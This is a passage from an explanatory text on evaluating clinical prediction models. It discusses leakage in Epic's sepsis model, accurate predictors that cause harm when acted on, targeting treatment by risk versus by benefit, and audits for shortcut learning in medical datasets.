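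The slight shortfall below 0.5 probably comes from taking the highest score of each stay, which gives longer stays more chances to score high. If a meaningless score had an independent 1% chance of passing the threshold at each prediction, a patient whose doctor orders tests after four hours would have had 12 predictions and an 11% chance of an alert. A patient who stays for 86 hours (the median for stays without sepsis) and never needs such an order would have had 258 predictions and a 93% chance. Real scores change slowly, so the effect is smaller, but it still lowers sepsis patients' highest scores relative to those of other patients. The shortfall therefore does not show that high scores protect against sepsis, or that reversing the ranking would give a useful model.

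An earlier cut-off also leaves the model with less data, so it is harder to establish how much of the fall comes from its reliance on doctors' suspicions. When the first order came, the records of sepsis patients held a median of 22 clinical orders, compared with 79 when they met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues therefore trained a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, more than half as large a drop as that of Epic's model, which fell from 0.62 to 0.47. The rest of the drop in Epic's model is consistent with leakage. Jenna Wiens, the study's senior author, told the university that she and her colleagues suspect that some inputs encode "clinician suspicion".

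Antibiotic orders were probably not the only input that reflected doctors' suspicion of sepsis. When the researchers removed the scores that came after a blood culture order, the AUROC fell to 0.53. It fell less when they removed only the scores that came after an antibiotic order. Doctors often order a culture when they already strongly suspect sepsis, so deleting antibiotics from the inputs would leave such clues in place.

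Evidence from emergency departments also suggests that the first version often alerted too late. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 visits to two county hospitals in Houston. Among patients who had both sepsis and an alert, half of the alerts came after sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was 0 minutes. Within a six-hour window, the model caught 14.7% of cases, and 7.6% of its alerts were correct. Doctors treated 3,180 patients for sepsis without any alert.

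### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and hospitals can train it further on their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 encounters in four American health systems after its introduction. Besides the usual evaluation, they repeated it with a cut-off at the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. They set each site's alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases:

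| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC before sepsis criteria | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before the first order | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Median warning before the first order, for correct alerts | 7.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.4 hours | 3.2 hours |
| Positive predictive value per patient | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03, so the new version evidently detects signs of sepsis that do not depend on these orders. It also did better on the same patients than the old version, which reached an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 before the criteria were met. In August 2025, 95 health organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

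Even so, at least 74% of flagged patients at every site did not have sepsis. The results also exclude 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, because those patients met the criteria within an hour, before a blood count was available, and Epic advises against using the scores until one is.

High AUROCs partly reflect which patients are included. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested a locally trained copy of the new version on 198,494 encounters in Massachusetts without showing staff the scores. The overall AUROC was 0.89, but about two-thirds of the patients went home from the emergency department, and few of those had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75. Including patients with minor problems, such as a sprained ankle, raises the AUROC because they are easy to distinguish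 from septic patients, which doctors can usually do without help.

Dutta and colleagues also applied the test of Kamran and colleagues and concluded that performance held up before treatment. Their evidence is weaker than it looks because they used Sepsis-3, a common research definition, and dated its onset to the first culture or antibiotics. A cut-off at the order for cultures or antibiotics therefore removed few of the scores used in the main analysis and could hardly lower the AUROC. When they moved the cut-off to the first lactate order, the AUROC dropped from 0.89 to 0.75. Part of that drop may come from a change in the patients compared, since a measure that rises with the share of true cases went up at the same time. In the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, a cut-off at the lactate order lowered the AUROC by at most 0.02, so it remains unclear whether performance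 holds up before treatment.

Both studies share a problem that no cut-off can remove. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as a case only if somebody took a culture and gave antibiotics. If the model flags a patient whose sepsis the doctors never notice, the evaluation records a false alarm. The label thus rewards anticipating what doctors will recognise, while the patients who most need a warning are those whom doctors would miss. (Where alerts are live, they may also prompt the very orders that define a case.)

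### One score per patient, or every score

A doctor receives alerts throughout a patient's stay and has to judge each one when it arrives. Most evaluations instead reduce the stay to its highest score. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, compared the two approaches on 31,951 stays in the Tufts hospitals near Boston, where the new version ran silently and without local training:

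| | Highest score per patient | Every hour's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Positive predictive value | 14.5% | 4% |
| False alerts per correct alert | 6 | 24 |

The per-patient method took a sepsis patient's highest score from the eight hours before sepsis began, and any other patient's highest score from the whole stay. Only someone who already knows who developed sepsis, and when, can choose scores this way. The method also discarded false alarms that a sepsis patient triggered before those eight hours. Patients without sepsis had little time to trigger false alarms, because their median stay was only 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis.

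The per-prediction method starts two hours after admission. Every hour, it takes the highest score from the previous two hours and checks whether sepsis begins in the next eight. Tuttle and colleagues computed the AUROC separately for each hour and then averaged them, so they compared patients at the same stage of their stay. Many hospitals mute alerts for a while after one has fired. With an eight-hour mute, the AUROC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms blocked later alerts that would have been correct.

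The figure of 0.62 is unusually low. Wong and colleagues also scored individual predictions, asking whether sepsis began within four hours, and found AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86. Their hospitals had trained the model on local patients. The researchers also presumably pooled predictions from all stages of the stay, which raises the AUROC of a model that gives high scores on arrival, when most sepsis begins. But their positive predictive values per prediction were only 2% to 4%, so the studies agree about the burden on staff. Depending on the site, staff would have to check 24 to 69 alerts to find one patient about to develop sepsis.

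### Scoring only what came before anyone acted

Kamran and colleagues' procedure applies well beyond sepsis. For each case, the evaluator finds the earliest recorded sign that somebody began acting on it, such as a test order or a referral, and uses only inputs and scores from before that moment. The evaluator then compares the results with the base rate and with a simple model without access to staff's actions. Cases on which nobody acted need a cut-off at a comparable stage, because a longer record would otherwise give them more chances of a high score.

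The cut-off also matters in training. A model trained on data from after treatment began can lower its loss by relying on the treatment, as expected from the last section's account of easily learned features. Kamran and colleagues advise developers to consider this when choosing the inputs and observation period.

Even when evaluators apply the test carefully, a model can pass it and still get part of its performance from the suspicions of staff. Doctors suspect an illness before they order anything, so the first order comes after somebody has noticed. Before that order, a worried nurse may take a patient's temperature more often, and a model can use the number of readings to make its prediction.

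More importantly, the test covers only the inputs. The spending predictor could pass it because it forecast the next year's costs from the previous year's claims. Its fault was in the label, and finding it required a second measure of health, independent of spending. The pneumonia model could also pass, because a history of asthma is on file long before a patient catches pneumonia. The doctors needed to know how often asthma patients would die if sent home, but doctors had seldom sent them home, so the records contained few such cases.

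## When an accurate prediction selects the wrong action

A rule that sent asthma patients home would have selected the wrong cases. This can happen even when a rule's predictor has no shortcuts, no leaked inputs and a sensible label.

A rule can aim at the cases most at risk or at the cases the action would help most. For the first aim, what matters is the baseline risk, P(Y given X, do(not treat)), which is how often the outcome would occur among similar cases if nobody acted. The second aim requires the treatment effect:

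P(Y given X, do(treat)) − P(Y given X, do(not treat))

Suppose treatment would lower one patient's risk of death from 60% to 58% and another's from 20% to 5%. The first patient's risk without treatment is three times as high, but treatment would lower the second patient's risk by 15 percentage points and the first's by only 2. A hospital with one free place that wants to prevent as many deaths as possible should treat the second patient. If it has places for a tenth of its patients, it should treat the tenth whose risk would fall the most.

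Predictors in use usually estimate P(Y given X) from all past cases, without separating treated from untreated cases, according to Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*. These predictors therefore go out of date when decisions about treatment change. For example, a court's risk scores may overestimate risk because they still reflect the years before a reform that made rearrests rarer. Liu and colleagues cite the term "zombie predictions" for such scores.

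### The tumour example

A patient's predicted survival can be a poor guide to whether treatment will help. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which a medical centre treats all its patients with end-stage cancer with radiotherapy. Because the treatment has side effects, experts advise using it less. The centre decides to reserve it for patients with the longest expected survival, for whom the side effects seem justifiable, and trains a predictor of six-month survival on its records. The only input is how fast the tumour grows. The predictor correctly gives patients with fast-growing tumours a lower chance of survival, since these tumours are more aggressive. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the new rule denies radiotherapy to the patients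 who would benefit, while those who still receive it get no benefit.

With invented numbers for 1,000 patients, the result looks like this:

| Policy | Survivors, slow tumours (500 patients) | Survivors, fast tumours (500 patients) | All survivors | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone (old) | 350 (70%) | 250 (50%) | 600 (60%) | 0.60 |
| Treat only slow tumours (new) | 350 (70%) | 150 (30%) | 500 (50%) | 0.70 |

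When a predictor has only two possible scores, its AUROC is the average of two shares. Here they are the share of survivors who had slow tumours and the share of the dead who had fast ones. Under the old policy these are 350 of 600 (58.3%) and 250 of 400 (62.5%), so the AUROC is 0.60. Under the new policy both are 350 of 500, so it is 0.70. The new policy causes 100 more deaths, and the AUROC rises because all of them occur among patients the predictor had already ranked lower.

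Growth rate affects survival, so it is not a shortcut here, and its link with survival becomes stronger when the centre acts on the score. Removing spurious features from the data would not have changed the predictor.

Doctors sometimes decide who gets treatment based on prognosis. Van Amsterdam and colleagues mention the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which is meant to spare patients with a poor prognosis from treatment that doctors expect to be futile. Whether such a rule does harm depends on how those patients would have responded to treatment, which doctors cannot tell from the prognosis alone.

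### When a rising AUROC means harm

Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a predictor self-fulfilling, for a given threshold, if its AUROC stays the same or rises once people act on it. They call it harmful for a group if that group's outcomes are worse under the new rule than under the old policy. The first definition differs from the everyday meaning of a self-fulfilling prophecy because the predicted probabilities need not come true. In the tumour example, the predicted 50% survival for fast tumours becomes wrong when the centre acts on it, but the ranking improves.

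Their main theorem states that a predictor can be both self-fulfilling and harmful, and that such predictors are not a rare exception. It covers a simple setting with one yes-or-no feature, one yes-or-no treatment and one yes-or-no outcome. It also has three conditions:

- The old policy treated everyone or nobody.
- The new rule treats one of the two groups and not the other.
- The mix of patients stays the same.

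If a treatment does not worsen the outcome in either group, and the new rule reserves it for patients with a good predicted outcome, the AUROC cannot fall, whatever its value was before. A hospital that withdraws an effective treatment from patients with a poor prognosis will therefore see no drop in AUROC.

The reason is that the new rule changes the treatment of only one group. The AUROC rises when the two groups' outcomes move apart, so either the group with the better outlook has improved or the other group has got worse. Which of these happened depends on the old policy, as the cases listed by van Amsterdam and colleagues show:

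| New rule | Old policy: treat everyone | Old policy: treat nobody |
|---|---|---|
| Treat patients with a good predicted outcome | A rise means harm, a fall means benefit | A rise means benefit, a fall means harm |
| Treat patients at high risk | A rise means benefit, a fall means harm | A rise means harm, a fall means benefit |

The tumour example belongs in the top left cell. Most prevention programmes resemble the bottom right cell because they offer something new to people at high risk. If such a programme works, fewer high-risk people have the bad outcome, so they become harder to distinguish from everyone else.

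Suppose the tumour example is reversed, and a centre that treated nobody starts to treat fast tumours because those patients are at higher risk. Survival rises from 50% to 60%, and the predictor's AUROC falls from 0.70 to 0.60. If the centre withdraws any predictor whose AUROC drops by that much, it will end a programme that saves 100 patients in every 1,000.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues simulated many populations with different risks and treatment effects to see whether harmful self-fulfilling predictors arise only in unusual circumstances. Such predictors appeared even when the treatment helped on average, its effect was moderate, and the two groups responded similarly. In some cases the AUROC rose by more than 0.1.

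The table is less useful in real hospitals, where doctors have usually treated some patients and not others, and where scores take many values. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave these cases to future work. They recommend the table only for judging a predictor that was already deployed without a proper evaluation.

Their definition of harm can also mislead when a treatment is scarce, because it classes as harmful any rule that takes an effective treatment away from a group, even if that rule is the best available. A fairer test compares rules that treat the same number of patients. In the tumour example, treating only the slow tumours leaves 500 survivors, while treating only the fast ones would leave 600, as many as treating everyone.

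### What calibration can detect

Checking calibration would have revealed the change. From the old records, the predictor learned survival rates of 70% for the slow group and 50% for the fast group. Under the new rule, the slow group's survival rate is still 70%, but the fast group's is 30%, which is 20 points below the prediction. AUROC doesn't detect this because it depends only on the order of the scores. In the reversed example, predicted survival is 30% and observed survival is 50%, so the gap is the same size in the other direction. The direction of the gap therefore shows whether the rule harms or helps patients, provided nothing else has changed, such as the centre's other treatments or the patients it admits.

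The usual response to poor calibration, refitting the predictor to recent data, is dangerous here. The refitted predictor would give patients with fast tumours a 30% chance of survival. It would be calibrated again, but it would make radiotherapy for these patients look even more futile (a later section covers retraining in detail).

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a predictor that is calibrated both before and after deployment has changed no outcomes. For each group,

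new survival rate − old survival rate = (new share treated − old share treated) × treatment effect

For the fast tumours this is (0 − 1) × 20 points, a fall of 20 points. If the predictor is calibrated both times, the old rate and the new rate both equal the group's score, so the left side is zero. One of the factors on the right must then also be zero, so either the group gets the same treatment as before or the treatment has no effect on it. The researchers conclude that such a predictor is useless for decisions.

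That conclusion is slightly too strong, because the theorem accounts only for the predicted outcome. If the centre had withdrawn radiotherapy from the slow tumours instead, the survival rates would have stayed at 70% and 50%, and the predictor would have remained calibrated. Half the patients would have avoided the side effects of a treatment that did not help them, which was the purpose of the new rule.

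The proof also assumes that each group has its own score. When many kinds of patients share a score, gains for some can cancel losses for others. In that case, calibration before and after shows only that the average outcome at each score has stayed the same, again assuming the mix of patients hasn't changed.

### Unemployment services in Kentucky

How often risk and benefit diverge in practice is an empirical question, and few programmes have tested it with random assignment. One that did is the American Worker Profiling and Reemployment Services system. It predicts how long people will stay on unemployment benefits and requires those with long predicted spells to attend employment or training services. Black, Smith and colleagues (2003) studied it in Kentucky in *Is The Threat Of Reemployment Services More Effective Than The Services Themselves?*

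Kentucky gave each claimant a score from 1 to 20, and local offices filled their places from the highest score down. At the score where an office ran out of places, it chose at random who had to take part. The researchers could therefore compare claimants who had the same score at the same office in the same week.

Black and colleagues estimate that, on average, the programme shortened the time on benefits by about 2.2 weeks, reduced payments by about $143 per person, and raised earnings over the following year by about $1,050. But they found no evidence that claimants with the longest predicted spells benefited more than others. Liu and colleagues cite this result to argue against targeting by risk alone. They describe predicted duration as generally unrelated to the effect, with claimants at moderate risk gaining the most. A more accurate predictor would not have solved the problem, since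 Kentucky's was already better than those of other states.

Many claimants left the benefit rolls when they learned that they would have to attend, before receiving any services. This timing suggests that the letter might prompt people who could find a job quickly to leave, while doing little for those with poor prospects. The experiment does not test this explanation. It also covers only claimants at the margin of selection, whose scores ranged from 6 to 19, so it does not directly measure the effect on those with the top score.

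Predicted risk can also partly indicate who will benefit from an action. In Cook County, Illinois, a decision chart recommended supervised release, such as electronic monitoring, for defendants whose predicted risk exceeded a threshold. Liu and colleagues estimate that supervision prevented slightly more missed court dates among riskier defendants, so choosing by risk was better than choosing at random. But at similar levels of risk, the effect was larger for white non-Hispanic defendants than for other groups. A single risk threshold therefore places some people under surveillance for little benefit. These estimates come from ordinary records, not a randomised trial, and Liu and colleagues caution that they are not enough to base policy on.

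### When prediction is enough

Some decisions need only a forecast. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) explain why in *Prediction Policy Problems*, using two people who are thinking about rain. One has to decide whether to carry an umbrella, and the other whether to pay for a rain dance during a drought. The value of a decision depends on the action and on an outcome Y, here rain, so a change in the action affects the payoff in two ways:

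d(payoff)/d(action) = ∂(payoff)/∂(action) + ∂(payoff)/∂Y · ∂Y/∂(action)

The first term is the direct value of the action for a given amount of rain. An umbrella is worth carrying only if it rains, so working out this term requires a forecast. The second term is the value of any change in the rain that the action causes. This term is zero for the umbrella, because umbrellas do not affect the weather. The first term is zero for the rain dance, so dancing is worthwhile only if it causes rain. Radiotherapy resembles the rain dance because its purpose is to change the outcome that the centre predicted.

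Kleinberg and colleagues use hip and knee replacement as their real example. The operation relieves pain for the rest of a patient's life, but recovery takes months, so it is largely futile for someone who will die within a year. They trained a predictor of death on the records of 65,395 Medicare patients who had the operation, and tested it on another 32,695. They left out deaths in the first month, which the surgery might have caused. About 4.2% of all patients died in the following 11 months, compared with 43.5% of the 1% with the highest predicted risk.

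The researchers then simulated replacing the riskiest 10% of surgical patients with eligible patients of roughly median risk. Across Medicare, this would avoid 10,512 futile operations a year and free $158 million for patients who would benefit. It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 high-risk patients who would have survived the year.

Even this case depends on assumptions about the treatment effect. If the patients most likely to die were also in the worst pain, they might gain the most from surgery while they lived. Kleinberg and colleagues found that visits for joint pain, physical therapy and joint injections did not vary significantly with predicted risk, which is indirect evidence that these patients were not in more pain than others. Liu and colleagues describe the distinction in terms of how much causal knowledge the decision-maker already has and how much must come from the data.

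Prediction can also be enough when an action does change the outcome, if its effect is known and uniform. But an effect that is uniform on one scale varies on another. The invented figures below show how many percentage points three treatments would take off a patient's risk:

| Baseline risk | Treatment that removes 10 points from every risk | Treatment that removes a quarter of every risk | Treatment that halves the odds |
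|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 5 | 8.9 |
| 50% | 10 | 12.5 | 16.7 |
| 90% | 10 | 22.5 | 8.2 |

Ranking patients by risk is no better than choosing them at random for the first treatment, but it is the best policy for the second, where the benefit grows in proportion to the risk. Preventive drugs for heart disease may be close to the second case, and van Amsterdam and colleagues expect people at high risk to gain more from cholesterol-lowering drugs than people at low risk. The third treatment helps patients at moderate risk the most, even though it multiplies every patient's odds by the same factor. This resembles the pattern Liu and colleagues describe in Kentucky.

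If an action almost always works, differences in its effect hardly matter. Liu and colleagues give the example of a Los Angeles programme that predicts who will become homeless and offers them cash. If the payment nearly always keeps people housed, the people who would benefit are those who would otherwise lose their homes.

There is also a statistical argument for ranking by risk. *Annotation-Assisted Learning of Treatment Policies From Multimodal Electronic Health Records* (2025) notes that ranking by risk can compete with ranking by estimated effect when risk and effect are strongly correlated, or when samples are too small to estimate effects well. Suppose 1,000 similar patients die at a rate of about 20%. The standard error of that rate, a measure of its typical sampling error, is 1.3 percentage points. If a random half of the patients received a treatment, the standard error of the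 estimated effect would be about twice as large, at 2.5 points. The effect is usually much smaller than the risk, so its relative error is larger still. A rule based on such noisy estimates may lead to worse choices than one based on a stable estimate of risk.

### Need as a ground for priority

The aim so far has been to prevent as many bad outcomes as possible, but a public agency may reasonably prefer to help the people who are worst off, even if others would gain more. Liu and colleagues accept this as a moral reason for ranking by baseline risk, and ask agencies to state it openly instead of defending the ranking as efficient. In the unemployment programme, long spells without work are a sign of hardship, so giving priority to claimants with long predicted spells can be fair even if the money would achieve more elsewhere.

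When a programme aims to reach people in need, predicting need accurately is part of the goal. Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026) studied such programmes in *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*. In one simulation, based on a survey of 4,694 Ethiopian households, a planner could spend money on cash transfers or on collecting data to identify poor households. When they counted only how many poor households received a transfer, adding a few recipients usually did far more good than collecting slightly more data. When they used a standard economic formula under which money is worth more to poorer people, better data became more valuable across much of the range they examined.

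With the setting used in the formula, a small transfer is worth about eight times as much to one household as to another that consumes twice as much. Because the effect of cash on a household's budget is also known in advance, ranking households by poverty is close to ranking them by benefit.

When a service's effects are uncertain, predicting who is at risk doesn't establish whether the service will help them. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues used German employment records to identify job seekers at risk of more than a year without work. Most of the gain from prediction came from data on people's past contact with the employment agency. But the researchers measured how many at-risk people receive support, not whether the support shortens anyone's unemployment.

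Need is a good reason to help somebody, but if a service does nothing for the people who are worst off, they should be offered a different one. Their need should also be measured by baseline risk rather than by the forecast under usual care, which made asthma patients look safe.

### Prediction under intervention

Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend that developers estimate outcomes under each available action, or estimate the treatment effect directly. The first approach, called prediction under intervention, replaces a patient's single score with an estimate of P(Y given X, do(a)) for each action a, such as the ten-year risk of a heart attack with and without a drug.

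Including treatment as an input does not ensure that a predictor provides these estimates. Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) observe in *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* that models of heart disease often associate blood pressure drugs with higher risk, even though the drugs lower it. One explanation is confounding, since doctors prescribe the drugs to people who are already at higher risk.

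A common remedy is to fix the weight of the treatment at a value from randomised trials and estimate the other weights from the data. This works for a single visit but can fail at the next one. Suppose a patient has a blood pressure of 140 and a ten-year risk of 20%, and a drug would cut that risk by a fifth, entirely by lowering blood pressure to 130. The model correctly predicts a risk of 16% with the drug. At the next visit, the patient is on the drug and has a blood pressure of 130. The lower pressure reduces the predicted risk to 16%, and the fixed treatment weight cuts it by another fifth, to 12.8%, so the model counts the same benefit twice.

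Sperrin and colleagues solve this by still entering the blood pressure from before treatment. They tested several versions on the records of 4 million patients in the United Kingdom. The corrected model gave consistent predictions across visits and ranked patients as well as before. A version that can handle many interventions, including changes in diet or exercise, was less well calibrated, with an average gap of 0.5 percentage points between predicted and observed risk. Adding a separate component for ordinary prediction at the first visit reduced the gap to 0.1 points.

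These figures compare predictions with what happened under the treatments that patients actually received. They cannot show whether the predictions for other treatments are right. That depends on assumptions, several of which no amount of routine data can confirm:

- **No unmeasured confounding.** The recorded features must include every common cause of treatment and outcome.
- **Overlap.** Every kind of patient must have had some chance of receiving each action.
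- **No interference.** Treating one person must not affect another's outcome. Job services may fail this test if one claimant takes a vacancy that another would have filled.
- **Transportability.** An effect borrowed from a trial must also hold in the population where doctors use the model, and the trial estimate must take account of the same features.
- **A correct causal diagram.** For the version with many interventions, developers must know which risk factors each intervention changes, and how those factors affect the outcome. They must also assume that lowering blood pressure by ten points has the same benefit however the patient achieves it.

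The tumour centre fails the second condition completely. It gave every patient radiotherapy, so no method could estimate survival without radiotherapy from its records alone.

A randomised trial can provide the missing comparison. Nobody can check a predicted effect for an individual, because each person either receives the treatment or does not, but researchers can group trial participants by predicted effect and compare treated with untreated patients in each group. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (2025) points out that the control group is also useful for evaluating ordinary predictors, because its outcomes show the baseline risk without distortion from the treatment. The tumour centre would need only a small trial. If it randomly assigned half of about 190 patients with fast-growing tumours to radiotherapy, it would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting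 the 20-point effect that its predictor could not show.

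## Finding shortcuts from the data and from subgroup results

Even a well-designed action rule can select the wrong cases if its predictor relies on a shortcut. Organisations that buy a predictor often can't inspect its weights, but they may be able to examine the training data and compare the predictions with outcomes, either of which can reveal shortcuts.

### Auditing the dataset

A shortcut has to be both predictive of the label and available to the model. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes G-AUDIT, a tool that scores each attribute recorded with the cases, such as age or hospital, on these two conditions, which it calls utility and detectability.

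Utility is the mutual information between the attribute A and the label Y:

utility = H(Y) − H(Y given A)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so utility is how much knowing the attribute reduces uncertainty about the label. In the pneumonia X-rays, the hospital's utility is about 0.11, the amount by which knowing the hospital lowered the average log loss. G-AUDIT rescales utility so that a perfect match scores 1, and corrects for the chance matches that an attribute with many values produces.

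To measure an attribute's detectability, G-AUDIT trains a separate model to predict the attribute from the input, then computes the mutual information between the predictions and the true values. If most pneumonia patients come from one hospital, this model could guess the hospital by recognising pneumonia, so G-AUDIT trains one model on the sick patients and another on the healthy ones. It doesn't split the data this way when the inputs cause the label, because splitting by label can then create a correlation. For example, if injuries and infections can both cause death, patients who died without an injury are more likely to have had an infection, even if the two are unrelated among patients in general.

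The researchers first audited a public collection of 25,331 skin lesion images, in which the task was to distinguish malignant from benign lesions:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

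The year and the image size are not medically related to cancer, but they can reveal which camera or clinic an image came from. Drenkow and colleagues had resized and cropped all the images to the same format before the audit, so traces of the original size must have survived in them.

For an evenly split label, a utility of 0.05 corresponds to a yes-or-no attribute that matches the label in about 63% of cases. To estimate how much harm such an attribute could do, the researchers added an artificial mark to the images and varied how often it matched the label. They tested the trained models on images where the mark always pointed to the wrong answer. When the mark had the same utility as the real attributes, the AUROC fell by about 0.2. This is close to a worst case, since the mark is perfectly detectable and few real attributes would completely reverse their correlation with the label at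 a new clinic.

The second audit covered 5,201 passages from medical notes, which models had to check for three kinds of stigmatising language about patients. For two of the three, clinical specialty had higher utility than the patient's race or sex. A model that relies on specialty could still treat groups differently, because all the obstetrics patients were women and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black.

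The third dataset contained 34,386 intensive care records, with death as the label. Many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as an absent temperature reading. Drugs that raise blood pressure and the use of a ventilator were also highly detectable. Like the unmeasured blood tests in the pneumonia data, these attributes partly reflect staff decisions. Under the same worst-case test, some attributes could lower the AUROC by as much as 0.2.

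A high score does not prove that an attribute is a shortcut, because core features also predict the label and are easy to detect. Drenkow and colleagues leave that judgement to medical experts. They also suggest that G-AUDIT would have flagged the chest drains that misled detectors of collapsed lungs, but the tool can only score recorded attributes, so it would have needed a record of which images show a drain.

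### Accuracy in the worst group

Once an auditor suspects that an attribute is a shortcut, the simplest test is to compute the trained model's accuracy separately for each group. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) uses the usual definition of a group, which is a combination of a label and a suspect attribute, such as waterbirds on land.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 photographs, 500 of waterbirds and 500 of landbirds, and 95% of each kind have the expected background. A model that uses only the background classifies 95% of the photographs correctly. It misclassifies all 25 waterbirds on land and all 25 landbirds on water, so its worst-group accuracy is zero.

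Worst-group accuracy can also be low by chance. If a model's true accuracy is 90% in each of 20 groups of 50 test cases, its lowest measured accuracy will typically be about 82%. A low result in one small group therefore needs confirmation on new cases. There may also be no real worst group. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) found that in ImageNetBG, a test built around misleading backgrounds, an ordinary model's accuracy barely varied between groups.

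Someone must also choose the groups. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) proposes a method for finding groups without labels, but still uses groups defined in advance to measure success.

### Cancer biomarkers on tissue slides

Oncologists choose some drugs according to a tumour's biomarkers, such as gene mutations. Laboratory tests for biomarkers are slow or expensive, so researchers have trained models to predict them from the images of stained tissue that hospitals already produce. But biomarkers often occur together. For example, colorectal cancers with microsatellite instability (MSI), a sign of faulty DNA repair, often also have a mutation in the gene BRAF. A model can therefore predict one fairly well by recognising the other. MSI is a reason to consider immunotherapy, while a BRAF mutation calls for drugs that block the gene's product, so confusing them could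 lead to the wrong treatment.

Muhammad Dawood and colleagues tested for this problem in *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images* (Nature Biomedical Engineering, 2026), using data from 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer. For each biomarker, they looked for other biomarkers and tumour characteristics that occurred with it unusually often or rarely, then measured the model's AUROC separately at each value of these variables. One such variable was tumour grade, a pathologist's rating of how abnormal the cells look.

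The researchers' replies in Nature Biomedical Engineering's *Peer Review File* include results for mutations of TP53, a gene that normally restrains tumours, in endometrial cancer. The models trained on one American collection, TCGA, and the researchers also tested them on another, CPTAC. TITAN is a large model that its developers had pretrained on 330,000 slides with pathology reports:

| AUROC for TP53 mutations | TCGA, all | TCGA, high grade | CPTAC, all | CPTAC, high grade |
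|---|---|---|---|---|
| TITAN features, one biomarker at a time | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| TITAN features, several biomarkers together | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.60 |

An invented example shows how grade can produce such results. Suppose 80 of 100 high-grade tumours have the mutation, compared with 20 of 100 low-grade tumours. A model that only recognises grade has an AUROC of 0.80 on all 200 tumours, because 80% of the mutated tumours are high-grade and 80% of the others are low-grade. Among tumours of the same grade, its AUROC is 0.5. If 60 of 100 high-grade tumours and 40 of 100 low-grade tumours at another hospital have the mutation, the model's overall AUROC there is 0.60. It would rise above 0.80 at a hospital where grade and mutation were more strongly linked than at the first, so a shortcut can also produce a good result at an outside site.

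Another model in the study had an AUROC of 0.70 among high-grade tumours in TCGA and 0.36 among those in CPTAC. Dawood and colleagues attribute the fall to TP53 mutations being more frequent in high-grade tumours in TCGA but less frequent in CPTAC. This explanation seems incomplete, because a model that relied only on grade would score about 0.5 in both groups. At 0.36, the model tended to rank tumours without the mutation above those with it. It may have used another feature whose link with the mutation reversed between the collections, or the group may have been small enough for chance to affect the score.

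A lower AUROC within one grade is not enough to prove that the model uses a shortcut. Tumours of the same grade look more alike, so they are harder to tell apart, just as septic patients were harder to identify once the patients with minor problems were gone. A mutation may also make a tumour more aggressive, in which case a high grade is partly an effect of the mutation and a legitimate clue to it. Still, a model that is less accurate within a grade is a poor basis for choosing between drugs for two high-grade tumours.

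According to the University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* (2026), the models reached accuracy of just over 80% on some tasks, while tumour grade alone reached around 75%. Pathologists already assess grade, so a model is useful only if it predicts better than grade does. Kim Branson of the drug company GSK, a co-author, said that without such a gain "we've just automated a shortcut".

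The first peer reviewer asked whether the problem was specific to the models in the study, since others had reported robust results. Dawood and colleagues added the TITAN models in response and found the same pattern. The reviewer also asked why an oncologist would accept a prediction with 90% accuracy when a standard stain gives the answer directly. The researchers agreed that current models should not replace laboratory tests, and suggested using the models to decide which patients to test first.

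The second reviewer suspected that differences between patient populations, or too few training cases in each subgroup, might explain the results. When the researchers trained separate models for each grade of breast cancer, the AUROC for TP53 fell from 0.84 to about 0.73. Among 717 White patients, the AUROC for the oestrogen receptor fell from 0.85 overall to 0.66 in the lowest grade, so racial differences were probably not the cause. But a model for one grade has fewer training cases than a model for all grades, so these results do not settle whether too few training cases contributed to the declines.

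The third reviewer called the study "an excellent paper", but asked what accuracy would be high enough for clinical use. Dawood and colleagues declined to name a threshold, because it depends on how common the biomarker is and how serious the consequences of errors are. Only this reviewer reported on the revised version before the journal accepted it, so the review file does not show whether the replies satisfied the other two.

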